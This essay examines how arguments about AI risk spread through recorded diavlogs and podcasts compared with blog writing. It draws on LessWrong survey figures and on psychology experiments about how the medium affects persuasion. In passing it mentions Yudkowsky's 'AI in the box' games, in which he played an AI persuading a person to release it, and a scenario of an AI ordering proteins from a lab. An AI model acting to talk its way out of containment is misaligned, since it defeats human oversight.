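Neither survey summary has a category for video or podcasts, but the surveys asked people who had followed a link which site it was on. The published lists include every site with at least three referrals. Bloggingheads isn't on either list, so at most two people clearly named it in each survey. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long story in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic, brought in 196 people in the first survey and 262 in the second.

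The closest thing to a podcast on the lists is Muehlhauser's website, Common Sense Atheism, which came first in 2011 with 18 people and tied for first in 2012 with 20. Muehlhauser posted both articles and his interviews there, and the surveys don't separate readers from listeners. Even if all of these people were listeners, they made up less than 2% of respondents. Aaronson's blog, where he had shared his diavlog among many other things, accounted for four people in 2012.

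These numbers probably understate how many people the videos brought to LessWrong. The site didn't exist when the Lanier conversation appeared, so a viewer who became a regular reader would have started at *Overcoming Bias*. If they later took the survey, they would naturally have chosen the answer in the table's first row, which doesn't show how they found that blog. One LessWrong user noticed this gap and asked people who had come from *Overcoming Bias* or the Harry Potter story how they had found those.

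The surveys also missed people who had left LessWrong and many who still used it. About 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments by 2012, but only about 600 of that year's respondents had ever commented. A person could also hear Hanson on EconTalk, start worrying about AI and never visit LessWrong. So the surveys are good evidence that recordings weren't a major route to LessWrong, but weak evidence about anything else.

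People who found the site did not necessarily agree with Yudkowsky about AI. Both surveys asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity. In 2011, 16.5% chose AI with bad goals and 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic. In 2012, 13.5% chose AI and 23% chose the pandemic. One reader wondered whether the Singularity Institute had communicated the issue badly, and another replied that if nearly everybody had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink. That reply is reasonable, and somebody can also take AI risk seriously and still think a pandemic is more likely.

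Respondents in 2012 had given an average of $309 that year to the Singularity Institute and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. But at least three-quarters of the 961 people who answered had given nothing, so a few large donors produced that average. Students were the largest group of respondents, which probably helps explain why so many gave nothing.

Few of the people most able to affect how AI would turn out used the site. Among survey respondents in 2011, 43 (about 4%) worked in AI and 41 worked for a government. But about a third worked in computer science more broadly, and the respondents' average age was 27, so some could have moved into AI later.

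Even people who arrived through a video were probably persuaded mostly by reading. The median respondent in 2011 spent 15 minutes a day on LessWrong, or 105 minutes a week, which is longer than the whole Lanier conversation.

### What can still be watched

Wright announced in April 2022 that Bloggingheads was ending and that its remaining shows would move to their own platforms, but the site stayed online. In May 2026 it still offered audio of a 2011 conversation between Horgan and Adams, and both audio and video of Wright's 2012 diavlog with JimM47. Neither conversation is about AI, but they show that the site has kept at least some files from those years.

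Old links are less dependable. Bloggingheads has changed its address format at least twice, and references to its 2007 episodes often lead to copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. These copies may preserve the topic list but not the video. The site also used to play its videos in Flash, which browsers no longer support, although viewers could download them in other formats.

The loss of a file would matter most for the Horgan and Lanier conversations, which have no known transcripts.

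### The same case in 2023

The page that preserves Horgan and Adams's conversation also advertises ten recent episodes of Wright's own show, five of them at least partly about AI. By comparison, Yudkowsky's four diavlogs with skeptics averaged little more than one a year. Wright still mainly covers politics, but that now includes AI.

Yudkowsky's appearance on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 shows how differently a general audience could receive him by then. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had invited him because of ChatGPT, which they said more than 100 million people had tried. Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT itself posed no danger. He then made much the same case as at Jane Street, including the AI that emails instructions to a laboratory and gets proteins back. To explain superintelligence, he compared it to market prices, which his hosts already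 understood an ordinary investor can't expect to beat.

Horgan and Lanier had resisted him from the start, but Adams said he didn't know enough to disagree. He recorded an introduction warning listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis. Hoffman said they had dropped their planned questions because nothing else seemed to matter by then. This made the episode more powerful outreach than any of the diavlogs, though it tested the argument less well.

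Yudkowsky had offered to come back for a second episode if enough listeners had questions, and he did. Faster transcription also suggests that demand had grown. The Aaronson diavlog had no transcript for more than three years, but within about two weeks of the *Bankless* episode, people had posted two transcripts and somebody had produced a third to correct the errors in those.

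## How speaking differed from writing

Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote far more about AI than they said on camera, and two of Yudkowsky's readers differed on whether recorded conversations were useful. One, who hadn't watched the Lanier video, called video and audio a distraction in intellectual matters because they give people's biases so much irrelevant material to work on. The other wanted as many diavlogs as possible because he found them entertaining and educational.

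### The chance to interrupt

In 2009 Yudkowsky, in *With whom shall I diavlog?*, asked LessWrong readers whom they wanted him to talk to on Bloggingheads. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cartoonist Scott Adams got the most votes, closely followed by the philosopher and longtime AI critic Hubert Dreyfus and by Hanson.

The reader who proposed Dennett wanted him and Yudkowsky to discuss whether there was more than a 5% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century. Dennett had said that the Singularity was possible in principle but implausible in the near future, and the reader expected one of them to change his mind if they talked for long enough. Others disagreed about what makes an opponent useful. One preferred an outsider, thinking that a conversation with Hanson would add little to what he and Yudkowsky had already written. Another wanted people who shared most of Yudkowsky's worldview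 but strongly disagreed on a few critical points. The recordings mostly support this second view, since Aaronson and Hanson fit that description and their conversations with Yudkowsky got much further into the argument about AI than Lanier's did.

One reader recalled that Hanson and Yudkowsky talked past each other a great deal in their blog dispute. Two others thought speaking would help, one because people can interrupt each other in person, and the other because essays make it much easier to avoid the central disagreement. Nobody in that exchange defended writing. The stage debate two years later was clearer than the posts, but only after half an hour of misunderstanding.

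Speakers did not always use the chance to interrupt. Yudkowsky thought he had been too reluctant to interrupt Lanier, and a disappointed viewer wondered whether he was too polite or the format just didn't suit him. He had similar trouble when he and the astrophysicist Adam Frank discussed whether religious experience is compatible with science. Frank kept returning to "the question of Being". A viewer objected that this, like "the question of Bunny Rabbits", is a noun phrase and not a question, so nobody can answer it.

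A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread explained why incoherent statements are hard to deal with live. You can ask your partner what they mean, but if the explanation is no better, you have only lost time. If you keep asking, your partner ends up talking for the whole hour. In writing, you can quote the sentence, say what's wrong with it and move on.

Frank also said that an ideal of pure reason is a poor substitute for what religion gives people, a point that deserved a better reply than it got. A viewer who thought Frank mostly talked nonsense considered this probably the most important question in the conversation, and heard no good answer to it. When someone in the comments asked him to expand, he described an uncle who claimed that quantum physics lets relatives read each other's minds, and who seemed to find this comforting after some hard blows. It took a few people writing at their own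 pace to produce a decent answer. Another commenter replied that false beliefs may sometimes leave people better off, but nobody can tell when without first reasoning accurately about the harms and benefits.

A commenter on Hanson's post about his diavlog with Will Wilkinson proposed online chat as the ideal medium. Chat lets people challenge each other quickly, gives them a few seconds to think and leaves an exact record. It also omits the speakers' faces and voices, which might or might not be an advantage.

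### How much fits into an hour

In that diavlog, Hanson and Wilkinson discussed subjects including bias, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), social status, self-deception and disagreement. Covering five subjects in an hour leaves an average of 12 minutes for each, which helps explain why the time seemed short to Hanson. At 136 words a minute, the pace of a recorded speech in one of the experiments described below, an hour holds about 8,200 words. Two people sharing the time equally would each say about 4,100 words, roughly the length of a long blog post, and some of those would be spent on greetings and misunderstandings.

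A writer can link a difficult term to an earlier post that defines it, which isn't possible in speech. Some viewers had read enough of Yudkowsky's blog to supply the definitions themselves. One said that during the Horgan and Lanier conversations, particular posts "clicked into place" as answers to almost every claim. Somebody who had come to Bloggingheads for the politics heard the same sentences without the definitions. Horgan got a proper account of Yudkowsky's views only in their later written interview.

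### Checking what somebody said

Yudkowsky also recorded a conversation with Wilkinson, about Barack Obama for the first 23 minutes and then about rationality. One listener thought Yudkowsky had claimed to be the first person to put the entire burden of rationality on fast, intuitive judgement, and asked whether that made a blog about careful reasoning pointless. Another listener corrected the quotation. Yudkowsky had told Wilkinson "you're the first person", so the view was Wilkinson's. The first listener had misheard a pronoun, and without a transcript, the only way to check was to find that part of the recording and listen again.

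Later in the same conversation, Wilkinson mentioned hearing that people in Germany shout at jaywalkers. A listener who lived there replied that jaywalking was common where he was and nobody shouted unless a driver had to brake or swerve. A writer could have looked this up or left it out. In conversation the remark passed in a few seconds, and the correction reached only people who read the comments. The remark had no bearing on AI, but speakers mention half-remembered history and experiments in the same way.

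Unlike ordinary talk, a recording let viewers link to an exact moment, which made disputes about what someone had said fairly easy to settle. About 29 minutes into the Lanier video, Lanier denied having made a certain statement, and a viewer insisted that he had and pointed out that it was on record. For harder questions, people went back to writing. One viewer asked Yudkowsky to discuss a point about quantum physics with Frank by email and publish the result.

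### Stillness, shirts and laughter

The most direct criticism of Yudkowsky's manner in his own thread came from a reader who thought he looked evasive or inattentive because he ignored the substance of what his partners said. The reader also thought he often went past confidence into "arrogant pomposity", and suggested that he ask neutral people for specific advice. The point about incoherent partners was a reply to this comment. It's a reasonable defence against the charge of evasiveness, but it doesn't address the charge of arrogance.

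Viewers of the Frank episode also commented on Yudkowsky's manner and appearance. He sat so still while Frank spoke that one viewer joked that he was a robot, or that he was diverting blood from his muscles to his brain. Another enjoyed the episodes but found him unnerving to watch. In his "AI in the box" games, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade someone to release it, and this viewer was glad he had stuck to text, saying that anybody would have let him out after five minutes of motionless staring. A third advised him not to fasten his top button without a tie, to buy shirts with larger collars and to zoom the camera out. This viewer apologised for being superficial, but thought such details could affect people's impression of him.

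People disagreed even about what they had seen. One viewer urged Yudkowsky to be as aggressive with the neuroscientist Christof Koch as he had been with Lanier, and less deferential than he had been with Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Yudkowsky himself had the opposite regret about Lanier.

Manner could help a speaker too. One viewer said that a few people on Bloggingheads laughed constantly and seemed very likable because of it. Another felt that Lanier's charm, patience and laughter were playing on the viewer's own biases, and resented it. In writing, Lanier would have had to rely more on his arguments.

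### When the equipment failed

The video of Yudkowsky's conversation with Wilkinson cut out at 47:37 because of a technical mistake that Yudkowsky said wasn't his. He linked to the full audio and recalled that there was some good material at the end. Wilkinson's remark about Germany, at 50:48, was therefore available only as audio. One viewer thought the video added little and that audio alone, or pictures related to the subject, would be better.

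Smaller technical faults could affect how a speaker came across. The viewer who joked about robots had also wondered whether the picture of Yudkowsky had frozen. Twenty minutes into the Lanier video, another viewer wished Lanier's connection would fail so Yudkowsky could talk alone.

### Experiments with difficult messages

We can't tell from these remarks how much was due to the medium and how much to the speaker, because the people who watched Yudkowsky and the people who read him weren't random groups receiving the same words. Psychologists have made that comparison with other speakers. *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (Chaiken, 1975) found that earlier reviewers had overstated the persuasive advantage of speech. In one of the studies it discusses, Japanese students who read a defence of American policy in the Cuban missile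 crisis moved towards its position, while those who heard it on tape didn't move significantly. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant either.

For her own experiment, Chaiken recruited 274 students and analysed the results of 252. They received a law student's argument that a company owed its workers no compensation for a lost Christmas bonus. Some read it, some heard an amateur actor deliver it, and some watched him on videotape, each for about seven minutes. The argument was about 955 words long and came in an easy and a difficult version with the same content. The easy version averaged 20 words a sentence, while the difficult one averaged 30 and used less familiar vocabulary. Another 47 students gave their opinions without receiving the argument.

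The table shows how far opinions moved towards the company's side on a 15-point scale, compared with the students who received no argument. The last column combines the easy and difficult versions.

| Medium | Opinion change, easy version | Opinion change, difficult version | Arguments recalled, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.94 | 4.73 | 2.37 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 | 1.98 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 | 1.92 |

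The order of the media depended on difficulty, and a pattern this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The gaps between individual media are less certain. By Chaiken's strict test, no two media clearly differed for the easy version, and only text and audio did for the difficult one. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a textbook chapter (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016), describes a 1976 article by Chaiken and her supervisor, Alice Eagly, with a design and conclusions that match the thesis.

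The argument for AI risk is unfamiliar and has several steps, so this finding favours text, particularly over podcasts. Chaiken's recall figures give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Readers recalled 79% of the arguments and viewers recalled 64%. If people remembered each of four steps independently at those rates, the chance of remembering all four would be

0.79⁴ ≈ 39% for readers

0.64⁴ ≈ 17% for viewers

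The real gap is probably smaller, since someone who remembers three steps is more likely than average to remember the fourth.

There are other reasons to expect a smaller gap for the AI recordings. At 250 words a minute, Chaiken's readers would have finished in under four minutes and had three left for rereading, while her listeners couldn't rewind. Bloggingheads viewers could. Chaiken also used the same words in every medium, whereas people usually use shorter sentences when they speak than when they write. Speaking could therefore make a message easier to understand when the prose is what makes it difficult, but it helps less when the idea itself is hard.

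In Kasper and Morris's *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, 24 business faculty and graduate students understood messages better by reading than by listening, but didn't find the written messages any easier. If that's typical, people who miss a step in a podcast may not realise it. The sample was small, though. The result may also hold only for simpler material, because Chaiken's students did tend to notice when the message was difficult.

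Education also matters. Stiff and Mongeau report a 2009 study in which people with no more than a high school education remembered news better from television than from newspapers or websites, while people with advanced degrees remembered it better from text. Writing was therefore probably the right choice for LessWrong's readers, but it may not have been for the general public that Bloggingheads and the podcasts hoped to reach.

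#### Confidence and pleasantness

Chaiken's actor delivered the speech confidently in some recordings and hesitantly in others. Students easily noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their opinions. So Yudkowsky's confidence may have irritated people without making them much more or less likely to agree with him. The experiment didn't test arrogance, though, and the actor, playing a law student, may have sounded confident without annoying anyone.

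Irritation could still matter by making the experience less pleasant. How pleasant students found the experience predicted their change of opinion slightly better than how much they remembered. The two together accounted for only about 19% of the variation, and people may simply enjoy hearing arguments that persuade them. Still, a viewer who is irritated by the speaker for an hour is probably harder to convince.

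Students who read the speech also rated its author as more expert and professional than those who heard or saw the actor did. Readers had no hesitant voice or awkward posture to judge. Most people who appeared on Bloggingheads were also amateurs on camera, so video may have made them seem less authoritative before anyone considered their arguments.

### Experiments with likable and unlikable speakers

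Chaiken and Eagly tested likability directly in a 1983 experiment. Skalski and Tamborini, who later adapted the procedure, report in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (2005) that the speech was about 700 words long and gave five arguments for dividing the university year into trimesters. In their adaptation, students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or criticised their university and its students, which made him likable or unlikable before he began.

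Skalski and Tamborini report that in the 1983 experiment, a likable speaker was more persuasive in audio and video than in print, while an unlikable one was more persuasive in print. Stiff and Mongeau group audio with print, and say that both suited the unlikable speaker better than video did. The difference matters for podcasts, because on Stiff and Mongeau's account a disliked speaker would be more persuasive in audio than on video. Skalski and Tamborini are probably right, since the original hypothesis, as quoted in Choriki's *Source versus message cues in persuasion* (1984), was that a speaker's characteristics matter more in "videotaped or audiotaped, rather than written, form".

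For Yudkowsky, this means that people who liked him should have found the videos more persuasive than his posts, and people who disliked him should have found them less so. The overall effect depends on how many viewers liked him and how many disliked him, which nobody counted. Unlike Chaiken and Eagly's students, some of these viewers disliked him because of the recording itself. Readers don't see the staring or the collar, so text would have removed part of the dislike as well as its influence. Some dislike would have remained, since confident prose also annoys people.

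Likability should also matter less to people who care about the subject. Chaiken (1980) found that it had no effect on highly involved readers, who responded to the number of arguments. A viewer who thought AI might arrive in their lifetime had much more reason to be involved than one who expected it in a few thousand years. The people hardest to convince about timing may therefore have paid the most attention to Yudkowsky's manner.

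*Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, a University of Maryland dissertation, complicates the advice to write. Female students read or heard an advertisement for a mobile phone after learning that its source was likable or unlikable, or expert or inexpert. Likability made more difference in audio, as in the earlier work, but expertise made more difference in writing. Yudkowsky had few of the usual academic credentials, as critics had noticed, so text would have hidden his manner but made his credentials matter more. Aaronson, who was at MIT, wouldn't have had that problem. An advertisement is very different from an argument about superintelligence, but the two findings do give conflicting predictions about whether writing would have helped Yudkowsky.

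The type of message may matter too. Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2008 study by Julia Braverman in which informational messages worked better in writing and personal testimonials worked better in audio. Although Yudkowsky could describe his own motives, his case was nearly all information, because nobody in 2009 had first-hand experience of a superintelligence.

#### Liking a speech without accepting it

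People can judge a speaker and a conclusion separately. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful language with powerless language, which typically includes hedges and hesitations, in print, audio and audiovisual messages. The medium changed how much the style affected agreement with the speaker's recommendation, but not how the style affected ratings of the speaker.

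Choriki describes an older example from 1923, when Malcolm Willey and Stuart Rice questioned students who had heard the politician William Jennings Bryan lecture against evolution. The students could tell his oratory from his logic, but many changed their beliefs anyway. One said that Bryan hadn't proved anything but had left the student undecided about where humans came from. But students who had already studied evolution came away believing in it more strongly.

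The reactions to Lanier looked rather like those of the second group, since many of Yudkowsky's readers finished the video more convinced that Lanier was wrong. But Willey and Rice had no group that read the lecture, so their study can't show that speech caused either reaction. In a 1982 review, which Choriki summarises, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson checked whether vivid presentations polarise audiences. They found no general increase in the spread of opinions across nine studies, and little support for the popular belief that television persuades better than writing.

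### Lies, voices and political videos

The reader who called video a distraction also remembered research from the 1990s in which "juries" judged most accurately from a transcript, less accurately from audio and worst from video. He couldn't find the reference, but he may have been thinking of a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Richard Wiseman, who interviewed the broadcaster Sir Robin Day twice about his favourite film. Day lied in one of the interviews. More than 41,000 people watched the interviews on television, heard them on the radio or read them in a newspaper, then voted on which one contained the lie. About 73% of listeners, 64% of readers and 52% of viewers chose correctly.

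If this was the study, the reader was right about video but had text and audio the wrong way round. Wiseman used only one liar, and people weren't randomly assigned to a medium, so radio listeners may have differed from television viewers in other ways. The result suggests that seeing Yudkowsky's face wouldn't have helped anyone judge whether he was sincere. However, hardly any of his critics doubted his sincerity, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong about AI.

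*The Humanizing Voice*, a 2017 paper by Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley, gives the best reason to speak to opponents rather than write to them. In experiments on divisive issues, people who heard someone explain a view they disagreed with judged that person to be more mentally capable and thoughtful than did people who read the same content. Vocal cues such as intonation seemed to cause the difference. On this evidence, a skeptic should have found Yudkowsky more reasonable on a podcast than on a blog.

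That conflicts with what Chaiken and Eagly's work predicts for people who dislike the speaker, though perhaps less than it seems. Schroeder and her colleagues studied people who disagreed with a speaker, and one can disagree with someone without disliking them. They also measured what listeners thought of the speaker's mind, whereas Chaiken and Eagly measured persuasion. A skeptic could hear Yudkowsky, decide he was thoughtful and remain just as sure he was wrong. Aaronson's attitude after their conversation was fairly close to this. But a voice that sounds arrogant to a listener might cancel the benefit, and neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

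In 2021 Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published the largest comparison of video and text, two experiments in which 7,609 Americans watched political videos, read transcripts of them or saw neither. Video made people more likely to believe that the events it showed had really happened, but it was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes and intentions. The AI diavlogs couldn't benefit much even from the effect on belief, because they showed two people talking about something that hadn't happened yet.

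That study is better evidence of the average effect than the older ones, because it used a much larger sample and many different messages. It doesn't rule out larger effects for particular speakers or for difficult arguments. Its videos were short and one-sided, like nearly all the messages in these experiments. LessWrong readers thought the main advantage of speech was the chance to interrupt and ask what the speaker meant, but nobody did this with the law student in Chaiken's recordings.

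None of these researchers tested the AI recordings, but somebody still could, because the Aaronson conversation survives as a transcript with links to the video and audio. An experimenter could randomly assign people to read, hear or watch it, then ask them to explain both men's reasons, rate each speaker and estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The estimates would mean much less now than in 2009, so the test would have to rely mainly on whether people could explain why the two men disagreed.
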